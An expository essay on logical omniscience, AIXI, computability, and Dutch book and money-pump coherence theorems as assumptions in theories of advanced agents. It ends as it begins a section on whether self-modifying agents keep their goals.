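# Logical omniscience and unlimited computation as assumptions in theories of advanced agents

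## Agents that know every consequence of what they know

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent already knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it believes. If such an agent knows the rules of chess, it also knows how a perfectly played game ends, and if it knows the definition of pi, it knows every digit. No person or program can do this, but probability theory, decision theory and much of game theory assume it, usually along with the assumption that the agent can compute for as long as it likes without penalty.

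Researchers who try to predict how very capable AI systems would behave adopted these theories along with their assumptions. Their theorems deal with whether an agent's beliefs or preferences leave it open to exploitation, whether an agent able to rewrite itself would keep its goals, and whether an agent could learn about a world larger than itself. Real agents have limited time and memory, so each theorem leaves open how much of its conclusion holds for them.

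### The Bayesian agent and the digits of pi

The agent in most of these theorems is a Bayesian expected-utility maximizer. It starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works and a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence comes in. When it observes some evidence $e$, it revises the probability of each hypothesis $h$ by Bayes' theorem:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

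For each available action, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's utility (a number for how much the agent values that outcome) by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest total.

The demand for omniscience comes from the term $P(e \mid h)$, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The agent can only assign this probability if it knows what the hypothesis implies. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a reasoner who does not know the consequences of a belief cannot tell how much credit the belief deserves for its predictions. For example, a physicist who has the right equations for a fluid but cannot solve them cannot tell whether a measurement supports the equations or counts against them.

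*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire, running an algorithm you know. You might be unsure of the output because the input was determined by a coin toss you did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, and looking at the coin settles it. You might also be unsure because you have not worked out what the program does, which could be to compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. This uncertainty is logical. You can reduce it by thinking, without observing anything new, and standard probability theory does not allow for it.

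Let $\varphi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that $\varphi$ is true. Then "$1+1=2$ implies $\varphi$" is also true, because an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The implication holds in every possible world, since the digit follows from arithmetic. The laws of probability require that $P(A) \le P(B)$ whenever $B$ holds in every possible world where $A$ does, so the agent must be at least as sure of $\varphi$ as it is that $1+1=2$. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the negation of $\varphi$ forces $P(\varphi)$ to be 0. A perfect Bayesian therefore cannot assign $\varphi$ the probability of about 10% that a sensible person would give it before doing the calculation.

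Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Giving up the inequality avoids the problem, but the inequality helps protect an agent from a Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose it money whatever happens.

The same difficulty arises in logic. In the standard formal treatment of knowledge, which Halpern and Pucella review in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every world the agent considers possible. Tautologies are true in every world, so the agent knows all of them. And if it knows $\varphi$ and knows that $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, it knows $\psi$. This is harmless in some applications, but it makes the treatment unusable in computer security, where one wants to reason about an adversary who cannot factor a large number, even though the factors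 follow from the number itself.

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to model an agent without logical omniscience. The first lists the sentences the agent knows. The second counts a sentence as known only if the agent is also aware of it. The third gives the agent an algorithm and counts as known every sentence to which the algorithm answers "yes". The fourth lets the agent entertain impossible worlds, in which logic fails. In their least restricted versions, all four are too permissive, because each can represent any finite set of sentences as the agent's knowledge, so no general law about knowledge holds. If the agent must consider at least one consistent world possible, some constraints return and the four approaches are no longer equivalent.

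Probability theory has the same problem. Several writers have proposed letting the agent ignore $P(A) \le P(B)$ until it has proved that $A$ implies $B$. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open which probabilities the agent should have before it finds the proof. A theory of limited reasoners that drops omniscience has to supply another standard, or any belief will count as rational.

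### Three idealizations

Discussions of ideal agents often conflate three assumptions that differ considerably in strength: that the agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, that it has unlimited but finite computing power, and that it can compute things no computer can.

Unlimited finite computing is the mildest assumption. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Unphysically large finite computer*, guesses that a clever approach might get about a googol ($10^{100}$) computations out of our universe, whereas $10^{10^{100}}$ would require outrunning the decay of protons and the second law of thermodynamics. A machine of the second size is physically absurd, but it is still an ordinary computer. It could find any digit of pi one cared to name and play perfect chess. It could not solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing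 proved that no program can do this. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Hypercomputer*, reserves that term for the imaginary device needed to answer such questions. The usual example is a halting oracle, a black box that gives the right answer for any ordinary program. Deciding whether programs that consult this oracle halt would take a stronger oracle.

The computing power that logical omniscience requires depends on what the agent can think about. If its beliefs are all finite combinations of simple statements joined by "and", "or" and "not", a truth table settles every question about what follows from what, and a large enough finite computer can fill in the table. No finite computer is enough if the agent can express ordinary mathematics and its beliefs obey the probability laws throughout, because, as Demski and Garrabrant infer from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of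 probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich logical theory.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on ideal learning agents, uses a scale from mathematical logic to describe how far a problem is beyond what a computer can solve. Three levels of that scale matter here.

A function is computable if a program can work out its value to any accuracy you ask for and then stop. For example, the probability that $n$ fair coin tosses come out in one particular order is computable because it is $2^{-n}$.

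A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising lower bounds that converge to its value, even if the program never shows how close they are. Let $M(x)$ be the probability that a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, prints output beginning with the string $x$ when its program is chosen by coin tosses. To approximate $M(x)$, run all programs in parallel, and whenever a program $p$ of length $|p|$ has finished printing $x$, add $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total. The total rises towards $M(x)$, but you never know how close it is, because a program that is still running might yet print $x$.

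A function is limit-computable if a program can produce guesses that converge on its value, even if they rise and fall along the way. The probability that the same machine continues with $y$, given that it has already printed $x$, is $M(xy)/M(x)$. The program approaches both numbers from below, so the estimated ratio rises when its estimate of the numerator grows and falls when its estimate of the denominator does. You can stop the program at any time and take its current guess, but you won't know how accurate it is. Approximating any function that isn't limit-computable, even in this weak sense, takes more than an ordinary computer and requires some kind of halting oracle.

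### The universal mixture and AIXI

The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines expected-utility choice with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At each time step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it averages over candidates. Leike writes the average, called a Bayesian mixture, as

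$$\xi(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{<t} \,\|\, a_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the class of candidate environments and $w(\nu)$ is the prior weight of $\nu$. The last factor is the probability that $\nu$ would have produced the percepts $e_{<t}$ (all those before time $t$) in response to the actions $a_{<t}$. After the agent has seen some percepts, each candidate's new weight is, again by Bayes' theorem, its term in the sum divided by the whole sum.

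In the universal mixture, $\mathcal{M}$ contains every lower semicomputable environment and the prior is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies $\nu$, so each additional bit halves the weight and simpler environments get more prior weight. These lengths depend on the choice of universal machine (in effect, the programming language), and nothing in the theory determines which choice is right.

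AIXI is the agent that maximizes expected reward under this mixture. Demski and Garrabrant give its rule for choosing the action at step $k$, when the last step that counts is $m$:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal machine, and $q$ is a program for it that represents a possible environment. The final sum runs over every program that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, outputs exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$. Each of these programs contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. To their left, sums over the possible next percepts alternate with maxima over the actions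 the agent could take at that point. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best present action rather than its value.

Updating needs no separate step. The actions and percepts before step $k$ are fixed at their actual values, so the sum excludes any program that would have output something else. Dividing by the total weight of the remaining programs would turn the weights into probabilities, but it wouldn't change any decision because it would scale every action's score equally.

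A small example of the formula has two steps, two levers (A and B), blank observations, and only two candidate programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Lever A pays | Lever B pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $q_2$ | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.4 | 1 |

Suppose the agent pulls A first. It gets 0.4 under either program and learns nothing. If it pulls A again, its total is 0.8 under both programs, for a score of $(1/4 + 1/8) \times 0.8 = 0.300$. Switching to B scores $1/4 \times 0.4 + 1/8 \times 1.4 = 0.275$. So the best plan that begins with A is worth 0.300.

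Suppose instead it pulls B first. If the reward is 0, only $q_1$ survives, the agent switches to A, and this branch contributes $1/4 \times 0.4 = 0.100$. If the reward is 1, only $q_2$ survives, the agent pulls B again, and this branch contributes $1/8 \times 2 = 0.250$. The plan is worth 0.350, so AIXI pulls B. Dividing by the total weight of 3/8 gives expected total rewards of about 0.93 for B and 0.80 for A. An agent that looked only one step ahead would pull A, which has an expected immediate reward of 0.4, against 0.33 for B. AIXI explores here without a bonus for curiosity, because its second action can depend on the first reward.

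$q_2$ could be changed so that lever B gives a reward of 1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd and 0 if it is even. The formula would then need the digit to score either lever, and AIXI would have it. The formula has no term for uncertainty about a digit AIXI hasn't worked out. Demski and Garrabrant describe such an agent as a character called Alexei, who plays a video game small enough to hold in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game does when he presses a given button.

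A large finite computer would be enough if AIXI had to consider only two short programs. But AIXI sums over all programs, and some of them never finish printing the required output. To weight each program correctly, the agent has to know which ones never finish, which would require solving the halting problem. AIXI is therefore uncomputable, even though the environments it is meant to learn are computable.

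### Realizability

The guarantees that theorists prove for agents like AIXI usually also assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero.

In the lever example, the agent can reason correctly from its hypotheses and still choose the worse lever if none of them is true. Suppose B really pays 0 on the first pull and 1 on the second. The agent tries B, gets nothing, eliminates $q_2$ and becomes certain of $q_1$, which is false. It then takes 0.4 from lever A when B would have paid 1.

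Leike considers the realizability assumption weak when the class is large, such as the class of all computable environments. He notes that quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable in their current form, and that a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, so our universe plausibly falls inside this class. Demski and Garrabrant set the physics aside and object that AIXI gets the truth into its hypothesis space by being far bigger than the world it has to learn. A real agent is part of its world, so an exact model of that world would have to include an exact model of the agent, including the model itself. They add that AIXI's predictions still have an accuracy guarantee without realizability, but the existing optimality results for its actions depend on it.

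### Why theorists idealize anyway

Chess is the standard example used to argue for studying agents nobody could build. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a famous chess-playing automaton, must have a man hidden inside it. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because chess moves, unlike steps in arithmetic, do not follow necessarily from the ones before. He lacked the idea of searching a tree of moves.

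*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a procedure, called minimax, that would play chess perfectly given unlimited computation. Since the drawing rules bring every game to an end, a program could in principle list all possible continuations, score the final positions, and work backwards on the assumption that each side always picks its best move. This requires far too much computation to carry out in practice. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2013) goes through the estimate. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives $10^{120}$ variations. That is $10^{20}$ times more than the googol of computations that Yudkowsky would grant the whole universe. Shannon went on to describe programs that could actually be run, which look a limited way ahead and then estimate the value of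 the position they have reached. It took another 47 years and further ideas, such as ways of skipping branches that cannot affect the result, before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Sceptics and defenders of idealization can both cite the history of computer chess. Sceptics can point out that knowing the ideal solution left almost all of the engineering undone. Defenders can reply that Shannon's rough estimate of a position approximated the value that a full search would find, whereas Poe could not have said what a chess machine should estimate. The defenders' case rests on the fact that any program that runs on a small computer also runs on an unlimited one, so if nobody can say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing, nobody can solve it with less. Faster hardware would not help someone stuck at that point, because they do not yet understand the problem.

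Leike sets computational limits aside for this reason. With unlimited computing, chess, Go and backgammon become trivial, but learning an unknown environment does not, because the agent must still decide when to exploit what it knows and when to risk exploring. He also proves that several proposed definitions of optimal behaviour fail in this setting, where limited computation cannot be the cause, and he leaves the search for a good definition open. He would take AIXI as a description of strong AI with the details of the learning algorithm left out, rather than as a blueprint, and he remarks that neural networks easily outperform the existing approximations to it. Whether AIXI describes the systems people build is an empirical question that no theorem about it can settle.

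The argument from unlimited computing is sound for impossibility results: if an unlimited agent cannot do a task, a limited agent cannot do the same task either. It does not show that a limited agent can do whatever an unlimited agent can, as the 47 years after Shannon's paper demonstrate. It also does not cover theorems about how an ideal agent would behave, which people quote most often when they make predictions about AI. An ideal agent may behave as it does only because of an ability that the limited agent lacks.

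Demski and Garrabrant defend idealization with an imagined exchange. A programmer complains that nobody could ever run the theorist's model, and the theorist replies that one studies the model to understand something that will also matter in programs one can run. They side with the theorist, but concede that sometimes the feature that makes a model intractable also makes it too unlike the thing one wanted to understand. They argue that an agent inside its world has to solve problems different in kind from AIXI's, and that better approximations to AIXI would not help with those.

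Assuming logical omniscience can remove the problem a theory is meant to study. An agent that knows every consequence of what it knows has no unproved conjectures, so it can't show us how to reason about one. Much the same happens with an agent that is deciding whether to build a successor. If it can simulate the successor exactly, the decision is easy, but only because the first agent is now larger than the second. The hard case is the one where the successor is more capable. Researchers who work this way can state exactly what the easy solution left out and require the next model to handle it. That depends on somebody noticing the omission, and if nobody can run the model, no failed test will reveal it.

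## What coherence theorems prove, and what they demand of a limited reasoner

The usual argument that a good reasoner should resemble the ideal Bayesian agent relies on coherence theorems. These theorems prove that an agent whose beliefs violate the laws of probability, or whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility, will in some situation accept a sure loss or pass up something it considers better. Many forecasters of advanced AI have concluded that capable systems will have coherent beliefs and preferences. The theorems alone don't establish this, partly because exact coherence takes more computation than any real agent has.

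### The Dutch book theorem

In the 1920s and 1930s Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti each proposed treating degrees of belief as betting prices. In de Finetti's version, an agent that assigns probability 0.60 to a claim A will buy or sell, for $0.60, a ticket worth $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. A bookie chooses whether the agent buys or sells.

Suppose the agent also gives not-A a probability of 0.60. The bookie sells it both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the agent gets $1 back and loses $0.20 whether or not A is true. If the agent had priced the tickets at $0.40 each, the bookie would have bought both for $0.80 and collected $1, and the agent would again have lost $0.20.

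De Finetti's theorem extends this to every violation of the probability laws for finite combinations of claims. For example, if two claims A and B cannot both be true, the laws require that $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B)$. Suppose the agent buys tickets on A and on B and sells a ticket on "A or B". The payouts always cancel, so the agent's net gain is $P(A \text{ or } B) - P(A) - P(B)$. If this is negative, the agent is certain to lose money. If it is positive, the bookie reverses all three trades, and the agent loses that amount instead.

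Conversely, if the agent's prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices loses in every case. The average gain from each ticket is zero under the agent's own probabilities, so the average gain from any such set of tickets is also zero, whereas a set that lost in every case would have a negative average.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) splits Dutch book arguments into three premises. The second is always a theorem, and the other two are philosophical. One of these connects beliefs to the bets an agent ought to accept, and the other infers irrationality from a sure loss. The philosopher David Lewis gave an argument of the same form for planning to update by Bayes' theorem, using bets made at two times.

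How much coherence demands of a limited reasoner depends on which cases count as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives three versions of the law about certainty. They require an agent to give probability 1 to the truths of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), to all logical truths, or to all necessary truths. The last version covers the digits of pi. A sensible person who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit would price a ticket that pays $1 if it is a 7 at $0.10. A bookie who has calculated the digit buys the ticket if it is a 7 and sells it otherwise, so the person loses $0.90 or $0.10. The digit could not have been different, so this counts as a loss in every possible case.

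*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the observation that a bookie can exploit an agent by knowing one logical fact the agent does not, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe from exploitation. Nobody calls a person irrational for losing a bet on a coin to someone who has already seen it land. A bookie who knows a digit that the agent hasn't computed has the same kind of advantage, and the theorem treats the two cases differently only because it assumes the agent knows every logical fact.

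### Money pumps

The corresponding argument for preferences is the money pump. In Yudkowsky's version, from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are about to get a mushroom slice, but they pay a penny to switch to pineapple. They then switch for free from pineapple to onion, and from onion to mushroom. They end up with the mushroom slice they would have had anyway and one penny less. Their strategy is dominated, meaning that another available strategy, here keeping the original slice, was certain to do better.

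The argument supports transitivity, the rule that an agent preferring X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. It assumes that the agent considers each swap on its own. An agent that foresaw all three offers could refuse the first, although the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has designed a money pump that also works on some agents that look ahead.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, and a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could swap them, save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. If no such rearrangement exists, his choices look as though he had put a single price on a life. Yudkowsky notes an exception for expensive items that do not fit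 into what remains of the budget. The exception matters for a limited agent, because choosing the best set of indivisible items under a budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. (A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of puzzles that people have failed to solve quickly in general.)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms exactly when they rank the gambles by the expected value of some utility function. Besides transitivity, the axioms are completeness (given two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent), continuity (roughly, no outcome is infinitely better than another) and independence (mixing the same third gamble into two others does not change which is better). Completeness is the axiom that critics of the forecasts about AI attack.

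### What exact coherence costs

An agent might give probabilities to $n$ propositional formulas built from $k$ simple statements. These probabilities are coherent if some probability distribution over the $2^k$ ways of marking the simple statements true or false reproduces all of them. With 100 simple statements there are about $10^{30}$ ways, so the agent cannot just list them.

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that deciding whether such beliefs are coherent is NP-complete. This means that it is NP-hard and that anyone can quickly check a proposed proof that the beliefs are coherent. The check is quick because coherent beliefs about $n$ formulas always fit a distribution that uses at most $n+1$ of the $2^k$ ways, which is short enough to write down. The problem is hard even for an agent with a single belief. If the agent gives one formula probability 1, its belief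 is coherent exactly when some way of marking the statements makes the formula true, and deciding whether one exists is satisfiability, the original NP-complete problem. Halpern and Pucella note that recognizing which formulas are true under every marking is co-NP-complete, which is the same difficulty with "yes" and "no" exchanged. So even the weakest of the three laws about certainty requires something that no known method can do quickly in general.

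Updating on evidence is also hard. Researchers often represent a large set of beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives each variable a table of its probabilities given the values of a few others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. To see why, suppose $m$ fair coin flips set the variables of a logical formula $F$. The probability that $F$ is true is the share of the $2^m$ coin patterns that make it true, so an agent that could calculate this probability exactly would know whether $F$ is satisfiable.

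An agent might settle for an approximation, and here it can get one cheaply by simulating the coins 10,000 times and counting, which usually comes within about 0.01. This stops working once the agent has evidence to take into account. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. Add an unrelated event $S$ with probability $2^{-2m}$, and let the agent learn that "$F$ or $S$" is true. If no coin pattern makes $F$ true, the probability of $F$ is now 0. If at least one does, then

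$$P(F \mid F \text{ or } S) \;\ge\; \frac{2^{-m}}{2^{-m} + 2^{-2m}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-m}}$$

which is almost 1 for any sizeable $m$. Even an estimate that might be off by 0.4 would tell the agent which case it is in, and so would solve satisfiability. Simulation does not help, because the evidence is so improbable that almost every simulated run contradicts it.

These are all worst-case results. Exact inference is fast when the network is a tree, for example, and an agent may seldom face the hard cases. But unless every NP problem can be solved quickly, no fast method can keep an agent coherent on every question.

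### Coherent beliefs about arithmetic

Extra time is not enough for an agent that can reason about arithmetic, because no program can decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. So no program can output probability 1 for exactly the theorems and a lower probability for every other sentence. An agent could try to avoid this problem by also assigning probability 1 to some sentences it cannot prove.

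Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can approximate coherent probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic as closely as desired, as Demski and Garrabrant had inferred from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The proof requires only that every theorem gets probability 1 and that probabilities add up when arithmetic proves that two sentences cannot both be true. If a program could approximate such probabilities, it could go through the sentences in order and add either each sentence or its negation to a collection, always keeping the probability of the collection so far above zero. At least one of the two choices always does this, and a close enough approximation will eventually identify one that does. The finished collection would be consistent, contain every theorem and settle every question in arithmetic, but Gödel's theorem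 shows that no program can produce such a collection.

A program that gave only rising lower bounds on the probabilities would do no better. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so a lower bound on one gives an upper bound on the other, and together the bounds would close in on the exact value. Mercier and colleagues build limit-computable probabilities that lie strictly between 0 and 1 and respond to evidence, but consider them useless to finite beings because the guesses come without error bounds. Statisticians also use methods whose guarantees hold only in the long run, but they usually know how fast those methods converge.

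A stronger requirement, common in older systems of inductive logic, sets the probability that some number has a given property equal to the limit of the probability that one of the first $n$ numbers has it. The motivation is that 0, 1, 2 and so on are all the numbers there are. Mercier and colleagues show that an agent that satisfies this requirement must give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of arithmetical truths, so these probabilities are not even limit-computable. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, whose 1982 system includes the requirement, knew of the problem and asked only that the probabilities of simple empirical sentences be definable. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the mathematics that scientific hypotheses need.

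### Weaker standards

I. J. Good was among the first to suggest that a limited reasoner's beliefs should be only approximately coherent. He later described "dynamic" probabilities, which change as a reasoner thinks, and used computer chess as an example.

Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) replaces what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. Someone may know A and know that A implies B without having inferred B, and for that person not-B is still possible. On this view, people are at fault only if what they know is enough to reveal the sure loss. The person who prices the digit of pi at $0.10 is blameless. So is someone who prices it at $0.70 for no reason, provided they price the other digits to match.

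Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal addressed a puzzle about scientific evidence. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity explains an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory, even though astronomers had known about the oddity for decades. If the evidence $e$ already has probability 1, Bayes' theorem gives $P(h \mid e) = P(h)$, so $e$ gives the theory $h$ no support. Garber answered that Einstein had learned a logical fact, that $h$ implies $e$. He let the agent treat "$h$ implies $e$" as a simple statement $T$ with no inner structure, and required only that $P(e \mid h \text{ and } T) = 1$. He proved that an agent can meet this requirement and still be unsure of $T$. Suppose the agent gives $h$ a probability of 0.20, and gives $T$ a probability of 0.60 if $h$ is true and 0.20 if $h$ is false. When it proves $T$, its probability for $h$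 rises to $0.12/(0.12 + 0.16)$, or about 0.43.

Garber's rules allow this increase but do not require it, since they don't determine the 0.60 and the 0.20. His agent must still know every truth of propositional logic, so it faces the same NP-hard problems. Garrabrant and colleagues report that Eells found flaws in both Garber's and Hacking's solutions. Mercier and colleagues nevertheless suggest a rule like Garber's as a possible route to computable probabilities for arithmetic.

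Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed measuring how incoherent an agent is by the largest sure loss a bookie can force, relative to the size of the bets. They adjust for size because doubling every bet doubles the loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent's prices are 0.51 for a claim and 0.51 for its negation, which leads to a sure loss of $0.02. The table compares this with other prices. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distance of each probability from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so lower is better.

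| Price of A | Price of not-A | Sure loss | Brier score if A is true | Brier score if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | $0.20 | 0.5200 | 0.5200 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | $0.02 | 0.5002 | 0.5002 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | $0.05 | 0.0325 | 1.5325 |

When each bet is for at most $1, the largest sure loss equals the smallest total change in prices that would restore coherence, which is 0.20 in the first row. By this measure, less incoherence means smaller sure losses, but not necessarily more accurate beliefs. An agent that moves from the first row to the last cuts its sure loss from $0.20 to $0.05, but if A is false, its beliefs become far less accurate. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved in 2018 that an agent can approach coherence in a way that both reduces its sure losses and makes its beliefs more accurate. Moving down the first three rows is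 an example. But to follow such a path exactly, an agent has to know which direction leads to coherence, which is again hard to compute.

The two kinds of penalty are closely connected. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, cites a proof that an agent is open to a Dutch book exactly when some other set of forecasts would score better however things turn out. He uses scores to define a standard for limited reasoners, under which the best method within a fixed limit on computing time is the one with the best average score over a whole class of questions. Judging a method on a single question is pointless, because the best method is then the one with the right answer built in. Judging by the worst question doesn't work either, because answering 1/2 to everything is then optimal unless a method can solve the problem exactly. Garrabrant and colleagues limit the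 bookies instead. Their logical induction criterion requires only that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the agent.

### From "advanced" to "coherent"

Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but claims that a powerful system would still look coherent to people. If we cannot see it defeating its own purposes, we may as well treat it as coherent, because any remaining incoherence will be too subtle for us to notice. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) quotes the slogan version, "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent", and argues against it.

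The claim assumes that something removes the violations people could notice. An exploiter could do so, but it has to compute too. A comment on the LessWrong post *Dutch books and decision theory* gives an example. An agent sells tickets on $n$ statements such as "p and not-q and r". Each ticket costs one dollar and pays $n+1$ dollars if its statement is true. A bookie who buys all of them for $n$ dollars is certain to profit exactly when at least one of the statements must be true, and deciding whether this condition holds is as hard as satisfiability.

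This protects the agent less than it seems to, because an exploiter can start from the answer. Someone who multiplies two large primes can offer bets on the factors of the product to an agent that has no practical way of finding them. The agent could protect itself by refusing bets from strangers, or by charging more to sell a ticket than it would pay to buy one, but de Finetti's setup allows neither. Outside that setup, how much an incoherent agent loses depends on who offers it bets and which ones it has to accept. Researchers have found Dutch books in the forecasts of language models, so even a quite capable system can be incoherent.

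Incoherent preferences can cause losses even when no one is exploiting them. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, about someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. If developers train a system on results, strategies that go in circles will score badly, and training will tend to remove them. This is a good reason to expect training to remove coherence violations that come up often and lower the score, but it gives no reason to expect the same for violations that rarely come up or don't affect the score.

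*Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) raises a different objection, that even a perfectly coherent agent need not pursue goals in the sense that worries people. A robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it does and 0 to every other history. A utility function like this can be constructed for any behaviour, so we can't predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function. The money pump argument has to exclude such functions, because the person with the pizza has lost something only if they care about pizza and pennies, and not about having made those particular swaps.

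Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. The twitching robot's utility function is a record of what the robot did, so it predicts nothing. A short utility function that correctly predicts what a system will do in many new situations is evidence of a goal. But this evidence has to come from studying the system, since the theorems do not limit how complicated a utility function can be.

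Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function to fit its behaviour. An agent with circular preferences still has conflicting aims and a reason to resolve them. Grace expects that resolving them will shift its behaviour towards consistently pursuing particular outcomes. Shah's argument does not refute this claim about a tendency. The strength of the tendency depends on whether the agent notices the conflict, whether fixing it is worth the effort, and whether the agent cared about outcomes to begin with.

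In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, attacks the argument at an earlier step. He says that people in AI safety have for years cited theorems showing that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, is about which preferences a utility function can represent, not about dominated strategies. Connecting it to dominated strategies requires a money-pump argument for each axiom, and Thornley argues that the one for completeness fails.

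Suppose an agent is choosing between a job in Paris, the same job with $1 less pay, and a job in Rome. It prefers the better-paid Paris job to the worse-paid one, but has no preference between Rome and either of them. This differs from indifference, because even a slight improvement would break an indifferent agent's tie. The agent might swap the better Paris job for Rome, then Rome for the worse Paris job, and end up $1 worse off. Thornley points out that it can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the better Paris job for Rome stays in Rome. It never follows a dominated strategy, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

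John Wentworth and David Lorell replied later in 2023 that an agent with gaps like these can sometimes do better by committing in advance to how it will fill them, which would push it towards complete preferences. That again depends on whether the agent sees the opportunity and can hold itself to the commitment. Limited memory may also push an agent towards complete preferences, because following Thornley's rule requires remembering every option it has turned down, while an agent that ranks all its options on one scale can forget them. An unbounded agent could remember them all without difficulty.

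## Whether an agent keeps its goals when it can rewrite itself

A program that can edit its own code could change the part that defines its goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid doing this, because it would understand that it is more likely to reach its goal if its future self works towards the same goal. An agent is reflectively stable if it chooses to keep its goals and its way of deciding even though it could change itself or build a different successor.

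Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent can tell what a changed version of itself would do. An agent that knows every consequence of its beliefs can always tell, but a limited agent has to estimate, find a proof, or run a test.

### A perfect optimizer loses nothing

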